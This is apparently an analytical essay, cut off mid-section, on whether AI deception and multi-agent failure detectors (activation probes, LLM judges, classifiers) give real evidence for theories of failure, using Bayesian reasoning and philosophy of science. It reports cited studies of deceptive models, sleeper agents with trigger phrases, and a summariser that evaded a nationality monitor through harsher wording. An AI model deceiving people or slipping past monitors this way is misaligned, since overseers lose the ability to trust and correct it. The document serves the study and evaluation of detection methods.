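# Whether AI Failure Detectors Give Independent Evidence for Theories of Failure

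## Theories of AI failure and the detectors used to test them

An AI failure detector is a procedure that scores what an AI system wrote, or the numbers computed inside it, for one kind of failure, such as a lie or a breakdown of coordination between software agents. Researchers usually build detectors from a failure catalogue, a collection of recorded or constructed failures with labels attached. Many of them also hold a theory of failure, which is a claim about what causes a class of failures. When the detector finds failures in new cases, people tend to treat its success as evidence for the theory. It should count as evidence only to the extent that the result could have counted against the theory, and researchers have often already used the theory to choose the cases and labels the detector depends on.

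Work on deception in large language models (LLMs) provides an example. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They gave the model the same factual sentence ("The blue whale is the...") as its own answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They labeled each copy according to its instruction and trained the probe to tell the two conditions apart. They discarded the last five tokens (words or word fragments) of each sentence so that the probe could not use the truth or falsity of the statement. On one set of test conversations, in which the model had explicit instructions to lie, this probe reached an AUROC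 of 0.984, which means it scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one 98.4% of the time.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes capture deceptive intent rather than the content of what the model says. Their main evidence is that, across 2,000 probes with varied settings, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of factual sentences for 2.5%. But the two training classes differ only in the instruction, so its wording would have the largest effect on performance whether the probe picked up intent, play-acting or the mere mention of deception. The same probe also scored 0.374, worse than chance, on a test of whether models under pressure contradict facts they know.

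### Three claims behind one score

"The probe detects deceptive intent" bundles together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The label claim is that the detector separates the transcripts somebody marked "deceptive" from those marked "honest". An AUROC of 0.984 directly supports this claim for the test set on which it was measured. The claim is also easy to establish, because a detector can use any consistent difference between the two groups of transcripts. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of each test set and tested them on the remaining 20%, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine sets out of ten.

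The behaviour claim is that the scores follow a real kind of behaviour that recurs outside the labelled collection. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this claim with a probe of almost the same design. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, questions such as whether the moon landing was staged, once as the default assistant and once in a role such as a conspiracy theorist. The probe separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.862, but the role instruction alone was enough to identify the false answers. When the researchers placed both answers under the same role instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.438. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting rule ("(13)" where the prompt specified square brackets) and the false answer obeyed it. The AUROC was 0.170, so the probe mostly ranked the answers the wrong way round.

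Obedience to instructions looks like a better account of what this probe follows than intent to deceive. A defender of the intent reading could reply that a model playing a flat-earther may not be trying to deceive anyone, so a detector of intent should score its true and false answers about the same. That fits the result of 0.438, which is close to chance, but it fits 0.170 much less well. One of Natarajan and colleagues' own examples also supports the obedience account. When the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, the default probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. The probe also flagged much harmless fiction.

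The causal claim is the theory itself, in this case that the model produces falsehoods because it intends to deceive. If the behaviour claim is false, the causal claim might still be true, since this particular probe might miss the model's intentions. Confirming the behaviour claim would not establish the causal claim either, because the same kind of behaviour can have more than one cause.

### Two pairs of rival theories

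The main rival theories of AI deception are that it is strategic and that it is conditioned. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They borrow a scale from research on animals. Passive deception, such as a stick insect's camouflage, is at the bottom. Conditioned deception comes next and is misleading behaviour in response to a cue, as when an opossum plays dead, or a dog whines at the door because whining has led to play in the garden. Strategic deception is at the top, as when a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe.

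If the dog keeps whining in front of an owner who plainly does not believe it, that suggests a learned response rather than a plan about the owner's beliefs. Distinguishing the two requires seeing how behaviour changes when the audience's beliefs change, and a single transcript records only one course of events. Smith and colleagues describe a model from earlier research that learned to summarise loan applications under a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. It began describing applicants of disfavoured nationalities in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The model may have planned the concealment, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording for certain nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could tell.

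High detector scores do not settle such cases. "Sleeper agents" are models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) notes that simple probes detected the triggered state with an AUROC above 0.99. A planned deception and a reflex might well both leave a trace that a probe can find, so a score supports one theory over the other only if it is more likely under that theory.

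The other pair of theories concerns multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents with separate roles pass messages to finish a task. One theory is that these systems fail because of design flaws such as unclear roles, poor hand-overs and missing checks. Its rival is that they fail because of the limits of the base model inside each agent. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent frameworks with six expert annotators and produced MAST, a taxonomy of fourteen failure modes grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. They argued that better base models alone would not remove the full range of failures, a conclusion that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes as grounds for redesigning systems. *ToMAS* (2026) makes a stronger claim, citing the taxonomy as showing that most failures trace back to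 specification and coordination and not to weak base models. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, more cautiously attribute a large share of failures to design and misalignment "rather than in the base model alone".

A count of "system design" failures cannot decide between the two theories, because it does not show whether a stronger model would have avoided those failures with the same design. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to its own agents and classified 44.2% of failures as system design. Yet Gemini 3 Flash had consistently fewer failures than the other two base models it compared, as the base-model theory predicts. *ToMAS*, however, points to studies in which simpler set-ups generally beat multi-agent ones at equal cost, which is hard to explain if the model is responsible for every failure. Both theories may be partly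 right about the same failure, if either a stronger model or an added check would have prevented it.

### From input to score

Researchers use four kinds of detector for most of this work. One of them, the probe, needs access to the model's internals. As the model processes a transcript, the researcher records a list of numbers, the activation vector *x*, for each token at a chosen layer. The probe computes a weighted sum plus a constant, *w·x + b*, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights *w* so that cases labelled as failures score high. Natarajan and colleagues used layer 20 and averaged over all tokens of the answer except the last five.

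An LLM judge is a language model prompted to label or score another model's transcript. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving gave GPT-5.5 Pro the transcript, including the subject model's written reasoning, but removed the system prompt so that the judge could not see any instruction to lie. The judge rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and ratings of 8 or above counted as lies. For agent failures, the judge typically reads the full log and names the agent at fault. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out that this requires the entire history to fit into one context. In *MASIF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro searched agent logs for hidden failures, and human auditors found 21 that it had missed in 11 of the logs.

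A fine-tuned classifier also reads text, but it learns its task from labelled examples rather than a prompt. Developers take a pretrained language model, attach a small output layer, and adjust the weights until the output matches the labels. The classifier then takes a new transcript and outputs a probability for each failure class. Unlike a probe, it can run on transcripts from a model whose internals are inaccessible.

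The remaining type of detector is a classifier on answer probabilities. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked a model 48 fixed yes/no questions after it had given a possibly false answer. Most of the questions were unrelated to that answer ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and the researchers reset the conversation after each one. They recorded each reply either as 1 for yes and 0 for no, or as the difference between the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the two words. A logistic regression turned the 48 numbers into a probability that the earlier answer was a lie. The yes/no version, trained on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, still reached an AUROC of 0.76 in role-played scenarios, such as a sales pitch, where the model had a motive to lie but no instruction to do so.

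Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that the detector's score correlated with how likely the model was to answer falsely later (0.84 to 0.96), and that the detector could fire on a model that had received a lying prompt but had not yet lied. They took this as a sign of "a latent intention or disposition" to lie. "Disposition" seems the safer word, because a model that has picked up a cue to keep giving false answers would produce the same pattern without having any view about what its listener believes.

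### Rates, AUROC and balanced accuracy

Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. The invented counts below illustrate one detector at two thresholds, on 100 transcripts labelled deceptive and 900 labelled honest.

| | Deceptive (100) | Honest (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at the lower threshold | 60 | 90 |
| Not flagged at the lower threshold | 40 | 810 |
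| Flagged at the higher threshold | 5 | 9 |
| Not flagged at the higher threshold | 95 | 891 |

The true positive rate is the share of deceptive cases that the detector flags, which is 60/100, or 0.60, at the lower threshold. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags, which is 90/900, or 0.10, so the true negative rate is 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, here 0.75, where chance is 0.5. Plain accuracy can mislead here because a detector that never flags anything would score 0.90, while this one scores 0.87. At the higher threshold, balanced accuracy drops to (0.05 + 0.99)/2 = 0.52.

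AUROC needs no threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one deceptive and one honest case, 90,000 in this example, in which the deceptive case has the higher score, with ties counting half. It also equals the area under a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance performance, and 0 means every honest case scores higher than every deceptive one.

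A detector can have a fairly good AUROC but a balanced accuracy close to chance. Cooney and colleagues tested a probe on models trained to conceal things. Its AUROC was 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52 with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

### Where a theory can enter

All these numbers measure agreement with labels. A theory can influence the score at five points, listed here in the order a researcher meets them.

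1. Choice of cases. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on failure patterns that better system design could improve, so a catalogue full of design failures was partly to be expected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that their systems all shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some MAST modes, such as loss of the conversation history, do not arise where each agent keeps its own context.

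2. Labels. In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that expert annotators differed over which step caused a failure in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the task should have gone. Sometimes one scheme overwrites another: in *VerifyMAS* (2026), an LLM converted the human annotations of an existing catalogue into fourteen error types fixed in advance. What should count as deception is under dispute as well.

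3. Reference cases, the examples that a detector treats as normal or honest. If the true answer is also the prescribed answer in every training case, a probe can learn either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports probes trained in this way that scored near zero on deceptive cases, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases reached 1.000.

4. Test models. Researchers often test detectors on model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a chosen fault. Cooney and colleagues kept only those runs in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They accept that this favoured the judge that reads such reasoning, which did best with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

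5. Scoring. Natarajan and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.797 when they pick the best deception-specific probe for each test set after seeing the results, against 0.721 for a single probe chosen beforehand. In the agent literature, benchmarks that accept only one root cause per failure had made LLM judges look almost random. In and colleagues found close agreement with human experts once the scoring allowed several.

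Even a detector that does not fully pass any of these tests can be worth running. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors, as one auditing tool among several, from a "strong hope" of high-confidence statements about what a model believes. The weak hope requires only that the score correlate with lying, or even with misbehaviour in general, because any signal better than chance helps an auditor choose which thousand transcripts to read. The strong hope requires something like 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, and Cooney and colleagues judge current detectors to be far from that.

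## How much a detector's result can support a theory

Anyone who cites a detector's success in support of a theory of failure has to say how likely that success would have been if the theory were false. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, links this ratio to belief:

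*odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio*

The odds are the probability that the theory is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 0.50 gives odds of 1. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises belief in the theory, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

### Two tests of one theory

Suppose a researcher is undecided about the theory that a model deceives strategically, and trains a probe on lies the model was instructed to tell. The probabilities here are illustrative, not measured. The first test uses new cases with the same kind of label as the training set. The probability of high accuracy is 0.95 if the theory is true and 0.90 if it is false, because the probe can succeed by picking up any regular difference between the two labelled groups. The second test uses a kind of failure absent from training, such as lies told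 under pressure without instruction. The probability of success on this test is 0.70 if the theory is true and 0.10 if it is false.

| Test | Success if true | Success if false | Ratio for success | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of label | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Unseen kind of failure | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.25 |

High accuracy on the first test raises the researcher's belief in the theory from 0.50 to 0.51. Success on the second test raises it to 0.88, and failure lowers it to 0.25. It would take 36 independent successes on tests like the first to match one success on the second, and tests that reuse one set of labels are not independent.

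A more accurate probe would not make the first test much stronger. Even if high accuracy were certain under the theory, the ratio would be only 1/0.90, or 1.11, and belief would reach 0.53. The researcher learns far more from a test that a false theory would probably fail. The value of 0.90 is plausible because Natarajan and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on most test sets after training on part of the same set. Figures for the second row would best come from transfer experiments, which try a detector on a new kind of deception.

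Each test leaves belief at 0.50 on average, weighting its two possible outcomes by their probabilities. In the first test, success has an overall probability of 0.925 and raises belief slightly, while failure has a probability of 0.075 and lowers it a lot. The average belief after a test always equals the belief before it, so a researcher who expects to become more confident whatever the result has got the probabilities wrong.

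The ratio for a theory is easy to confuse with the ratio for a single transcript. At the lower threshold in the previous section's invented table, the detector flagged 60% of deceptive transcripts and 10% of honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of deception by 6. This ratio applies only to the transcript's label and is not evidence about why the model wrote the transcript.

The probability of success if the theory is false is the hardest number to set, because the theory can be false in many ways. Suppose the strategic theory has two rivals. Under the first, the probe tracks obedience to instructions, and success on the unseen failure has a probability of 0.05. Under the second, it tracks any conflict between what the model has stored and what it writes, and the probability is 0.55. If the researcher gives these rivals weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.10, the value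 in the table. With equal weights, the average rises to 0.30, the ratio drops from 7 to 2.3, and belief in the strategic theory after a success is only 0.70.

*Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) discusses the same difficulty for climate models, where nobody can list all the alternatives. Showing that evidence supports a theory over a specified rival is much easier than showing that it supports the theory over everything else that might be true. For detectors, this suggests making the weaker claim, for instance that a result favours strategic deception over obedience, and stating that limit explicitly.

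### Instruments that assume the theory

Around 1960, the philosophers of science Norwood Russell Hanson, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that observation is theory-laden, meaning that what scientists observe depends partly on what they already believe. For example, a doctor who infers a fever from a thermometer reading of 38°C has to rely on assumptions about how thermometers work. If all observation is like this, tests of theories might seem circular, because scientists could only confirm what they already believed.

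In his Routledge encyclopedia entry *Observation* (1998), Peter Kosso points out that the history of science contains plenty of observations that went against the observers' own theories. He accepts that theory shapes every observation, but it need not be the theory being tested. A probe, for example, relies on the assumption that a weighted sum of activations can carry information about behaviour, which favours neither side when the question is whether deception is strategic or conditioned. But the probe also depends on someone's decision about which transcripts are deceptive. If that person used the strategic theory to decide, the probe's result depends on the theory being tested.

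The sociologist Harry Collins was more pessimistic in *Changing Order* (1985). One of his cases was the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves. Other laboratories looked and found nothing. Collins argued that to decide whether a detector works, physicists need to know whether it gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether there are waves strong enough to detect, and finding that out takes a working detector. He called this loop the experimenter's regress. Weber had a technical answer to each objection, and on Collins's account, scientists settled the dispute by negotiation because no decisive experiment was available.

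Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that experimenters can check an instrument without settling the disputed question first. They do this mainly by calibration, feeding the instrument a known signal to see whether it responds. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their detectors, which registered the pulses but detected no waves. Collins answered that calibration works only if the artificial pulse is similar enough to a real signal.

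Instructed lies and model organisms serve the same purpose in deception research as artificial pulses did in tests of Weber's detectors. A probe that detects them passes a calibration test in Franklin's sense. The test is useful because a probe that missed them would be hard to trust on anything else. But Collins's objection seems stronger here than it was against Weber's critics. Physicists had a well-tested theory of how a metal bar responds to energy, whatever its source, while nobody has a comparable theory of how an instructed lie relates to an uninstructed one inside a language model.

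Testing the law of the lever on a seesaw can be circular. The law implies that a board balances when weight times distance from the pivot is equal on both sides, so testing it with two people on a seesaw requires weighing them. If the only scale available is a beam balance, its readings are correct only if the law is true. A spring scale avoids this circularity because it works on a different principle. *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues, 2019) takes this example from the philosophers Joseph Sneed and Wolfgang Stegmüller.

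Schamoni and colleagues found the same structure in hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Earlier systems generated their labels automatically from clinical criteria such as a heart rate above 90 beats per minute. The same measurements were inputs to the model, so it could do well just by recovering the rule behind the labels. To get an independent standard, Schamoni and colleagues asked senior intensive-care physicians to record a daily judgement on each of 620 patients, and told them not to apply the guidelines strictly. The physicians agreed closely with each other (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but labels computed from the official definition agreed only weakly with theirs (0.34 on a similar scale). The physicians had presumably learned from the same guidelines, so they were only partly independent of them, but the weak agreement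 shows that they did more than apply the official rule.

The philosopher Clark Glymour argued that a test of a theory can use the theory itself. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980) he described "bootstrapping", in which scientists use part of a theory, or even the hypothesis under test, to compute a quantity from the data, and then check whether the computed values fit the hypothesis. This counts as a test as long as some possible data would have failed to fit. Suppose a 20 kg block two metres from the pivot of a seesaw balances a child sitting one metre from it on the other side. By the law of the lever, the child weighs 40 kg. This doesn't yet test the law, because any balance point would have given some weight. But if the block is moved to one metre, the law implies that a 40 kg child will balance it at half a metre. If the board tips instead, that counts against the law, even though the law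 was used to calculate the child's weight.

Researchers could do the same with a theory of deception. They could use the strategic theory to label a first set of transcripts, train a probe on them, and derive a prediction that the labels do not guarantee, such as that scores will fall once the model learns that its listener already knows the truth. This test would meet Glymour's standard, but the standard is weak because it requires only that a refutation was possible. The first test in the worked example also meets it, since high accuracy was not guaranteed, yet that test changes belief in the theory by only one percentage point.

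### Using the same data twice

Researchers often use a failure catalogue to develop a theory and then report how well the theory fits the same catalogue. John Worrall's work on use-novelty, the idea that data support a theory only if they were not used to build it, suggests discounting this fit. Steele and Werndl quote him as saying that data a scientist uses to choose a specific version of an accepted general theory may support that version as strongly as possible but give the general theory no support. A catalogue might show that deceptive intent is easiest to read at layer 20, not layer 30. If the researcher assumed from the start that there was an intent to read, the catalogue does not support that assumption.

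Steele and Werndl agree with Worrall that data used for tuning cannot support a general theory everyone already accepts, because belief in it cannot rise any further. They reject the wider rule that such data can never support a general theory. Their argument relies on the fact that the probability of the data under a general theory is the average of their probabilities under its specific versions, weighted by how plausible each version was beforehand. For example, two rival theories might each have four equally plausible versions. If the data have probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 under the versions of the first theory, and 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 under those of the second, the averages are 0.35 and 0.25. The data then favour the first theory by a ratio of 1.4, and the same data also identify the best version of each theory.

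Steele and Werndl find this pattern in published climate science. Harvey and Kaufmann compared models in which only human influences drive the climate with models that also include natural influences. They used the temperature record both to compare the two families and to tune two uncertain quantities, the cooling effect of airborne particles and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Every version in the best-fitting group included natural influences. Steele and Werndl conclude that the record legitimately supported that family even though Harvey and Kaufmann had also used it for tuning.

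The argument supports detector research much less than it might appear to. Harvey and Kaufmann's data favoured one family because the other could not fit the data as well, however they tuned it. If a researcher tunes an intent theory and an obedience theory on transcripts where the instruction determines the label, both will fit almost perfectly and the ratio will stay close to 1. Such transcripts cannot be used to distinguish the two theories, so testing on new ones of the same kind would not help.

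Counting the same evidence twice is a kind of double use that is an error on every account. Steele and Werndl describe a detective who names a rich visitor as the most likely murderer because of an earring and some hair at the scene, and then cites the same earring and hair as further confirmation. Likelihood ratios should be multiplied only for independent pieces of evidence. Starting from even odds, a single result with a ratio of 7 should raise belief to 0.88, but counting it twice gives a ratio of 49 and raises belief to 0.98. A researcher makes this mistake by proposing a theory because it fits a catalogue, treating it as likely for that reason, and then reporting the same fit as new evidence.

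Steele and Werndl's *Model-Selection Theory* calls the usual intuitions about double-counting "too crude" but does not dismiss them. *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, also by Steele and Werndl, finds that cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, provides some of what people want from separate data.

On Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing, a result supports a hypothesis only if the test would very probably have produced a less favorable result had the hypothesis been false. She treats earlier use of the data as secondary, so she does not accept Worrall's conclusion either. Her approach is particularly good at exposing selective reporting. Suppose a researcher tries ten probes on the unseen kind of failure and reports only the best. If the theory is false, each probe has a 0.10 chance of success. If those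 chances are independent, the probability that at least one probe succeeds is 0.65, so the test was not severe.

A Bayesian can reach the same verdict by describing the evidence correctly, as "the best of ten probes succeeded" rather than "a probe succeeded". If each probe has a 0.70 chance of succeeding when the theory is true, the ratio is then about 1.5 and belief in the theory rises from 0.50 to 0.61, compared with 0.88 for one probe chosen in advance. Mayo and the Bayesians still disagree in principle, because she judges a test by how often it would mislead, without assigning probabilities to theories, while a Bayesian needs those probabilities to say what anyone should believe. I expect their practical advice to agree for most detector results, provided that researchers report how many probes, layers and prompts they tried.

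### When detectors agree

If one detector's success is weak evidence, several detectors that agree may look stronger. How much stronger depends on whether they would all go wrong together. Suppose that the theory is false, and that with probability *s* all the detectors inherit one error from shared labels, which makes every one of them fire. Otherwise each fires by mistake with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* detectors all fire is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*qⁿ*. If all of them are certain to fire when the theory is true, the likelihood ratio is

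*1 / (s + (1 − s)qⁿ)*

The table gives this ratio for *q* = 0.2, again with illustrative numbers.

| Agreeing detectors | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.05 | *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 25 | 11 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 125 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 20 | 3.3 |
| No limit | no ceiling | 20 | 3.3 |

With *s* = 0.3, the second detector raises the ratio from 2.3 to 3.0, and adding more detectors cannot raise it above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Cutting *s* to 0.1 would raise the ratio for two detectors to 7.4, more than twice that limit.

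The columns exaggerate the contrast a little, because a detector that can inherit an error also has a higher error rate overall. With *s* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.2, each detector fires by mistake 44% of the time. Two fully independent detectors with that same rate would give a ratio of 5.2, and five would give 61.

Because real detectors also miss things, agreement among more of them can support a theory less. Suppose the inherited error, when present, makes every detector fire whether or not the theory is true, and that without the error each detector fires with a probability of 0.9 if the theory is true. Two agreeing detectors then give a ratio of 2.6, five give 2.4 and ten give 1.8. Ten imperfect detectors should sometimes disagree, so if they never do, a shared error becomes the more likely explanation.

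Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, study the related question of whether to repeat a test with the same instrument or a new one. In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability *r*, and a reliable instrument's reports are always true. An unreliable instrument gives a positive report with probability *a*, whatever the facts. They start with a hypothesis that has a probability of 1/2 and an observable consequence that has a probability of 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. If *r* and *a* are both 1/2, one positive report of the consequence raises the hypothesis's probability to 5/8.

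Bovens and Hartmann show that a second positive report favours the consequence more when it comes from a different instrument only if 1 − 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than zero, where *r* is the probability that an instrument is reliable and *a* is the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive report. When *r* and *a* are both 0.5, the condition holds, and two reports favour the consequence by a ratio of 9 if they come from separate instruments and 5 if they come from the same one. When *r* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.1, the condition fails, and the ratios are 28 for separate instruments and 44 for the same one. An unreliable instrument that rarely gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so a second positive report from the same instrument is good evidence that it works.

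They also show that a second positive result can lower confidence in a theory. Suppose a detector has a 0.2 chance of working and, if it does not work, flags 90% of everything. It is used to check two different consequences of a theory, each with a probability of 0.3 if the theory is true and 0.1 if it is false. The first flag raises belief in the theory from 0.500 to 0.513. The second lowers it to 0.506, because two flags make it more likely that the detector flags almost everything. The changes are tiny, but their direction matters for a probe like Natarajan and colleagues', which flagged a good deal of harmless fiction.

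How far these results carry over depends on how an unreliable detector behaves. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that Bovens and Hartmann treat every unreliable source as a randomizer. In his own model, an unreliable source is biased and always gives the same report. If a source has a 0.3 chance of being biased towards success and is otherwise perfect, repeating its test leaves the likelihood ratio at 3.3, while a second, independent source raises it to 11. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, allow a biased source to give some negative reports, and find that under certain conditions repeating a test with one source can again give stronger support than using different sources.

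Labels that assume a theory bias detectors in one direction, so Claveau's biased source fits better here. Running the same probe on more transcripts, or training five probes on one catalogue, uses the same source again. A probe and an LLM judge work in completely different ways, but they may still not count as separate sources, because they can share an error if both learned or received the same definition of deception. Cooney and colleagues moved towards a smaller *s* by hiding the system prompt from their judge.

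### Shared errors among language models

Software engineers learned a similar lesson decades ago from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the expectation that their mistakes will rarely coincide. As *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts, Knight and Leveson tested this experimentally and found that separately written versions can fail together. Researchers have now measured shared failures in language models, but mostly on tasks other than failure detection, so the numbers below are a guide to what *s* might be, not estimates of it.

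*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 400 model entries on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. Some of that excess must come from wrong options that are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But the overlap was greater for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even after allowing for company.

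Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. An LLM judge used to detect lies has the same weakness, since it will miss a falsehood that it would have produced itself.

The effective sample size of a panel of judges is the number of independent judges it is equivalent to. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it equals *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), which approaches 1/*ρ* as judges are added. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent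 ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are debatable, but variation in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges.

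Using more accurate judges does not make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Although these three models came from different developers, they shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

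These figures can be put roughly into the shared-error formula. Two judges that each err on 8% of cases, with a correlation of 0.56, both err on nearly 5%, compared with 0.6% for independent judges. If the same rates held for a false theory, one judge would give a likelihood ratio of 12.5 and two agreeing judges about 21, compared with 156 if they were independent. Adding more judges of the same kind would not raise the ratio past about 22. That is still substantial support. The ratio is much higher than the invented 3.3 because the inherited error is rare here, which it would not be in a catalogue whose labels presuppose the theory.

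Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five weaker open models to six frontier ones. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models from different developers (91.5% against 93.3%), so a more independent panel can be less accurate. They also showed that ignoring the dependence between judges can affect a study's results. A significance test that counted every vote as a separate observation found a difference between two sets of responses in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that counted each item once did not.

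Detectors of different kinds can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. They expected the two designs to make different errors, but the LLM judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On all seven sets of graded criteria, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, in which case part of the shared "error" lies in the labels.

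All these studies count an error as a departure from the reference label, which limits what they can show about circularity. If the label is mistaken, a detector that repeats the mistake is scored as correct, and the measured correlation leaves out that shared mistake. Hossain and colleagues showed how misleading the measure can be by reversing the reference labels on up to 20% of pairs. They chose pairs where a group of judges with the same bias had already backed the response that now counted as wrong. The apparent number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the share of correct verdicts among those with strong agreement fell to 79%. Detectors trained on a single failure catalogue could look just as independent when scored against that catalogue's labels, so an estimate of *s* has to use labels from another source.

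## How assumptions enter the labels

Sepsis prediction is the clearest case of a label that contains an assumption, because the assumption is a written formula. The current definition, Sepsis-3, requires an infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems from routine measurements. The liver's part of the score depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. It starts at 0 and rises by one at 1.2, 1.9, 5.9 and 11.9 milligrams per decilitre. A model that receives bilirubin as an input and the liver score as its label only has to learn these four cut-offs.

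*False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) cites a review of 22 studies that used machine learning to predict sepsis. All but one computed their labels from a definition of sepsis based on measurements that were also in the dataset. The accuracy of such a model is almost no evidence that the definition is right (a likelihood ratio of about 1), because it would be just as high if the definition missed the disease.

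### A test for circular labels

Hagmann and Riezler devised a test that finds the defining inputs without prior knowledge of the formula. It relies on generalized additive models, which predict a label as a sum of separate curves, one for each input:

*predicted label = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)*

Each curve can take almost any smooth shape, and a researcher can plot it to see what its input contributes. An input whose curve is flat at zero contributes nothing.

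The measure of fit is explained deviance:

*D² = 1 − (deviance of the model) / (deviance of a constant guess)*

For numerical scores like these, the deviance is proportional to the sum of squared errors. Suppose four patients have scores of 0, 0, 2 and 2. Predicting the mean score, 1, for every patient gives a total squared error of 4. A model that predicts 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5 has a total squared error of 1, so its D² is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

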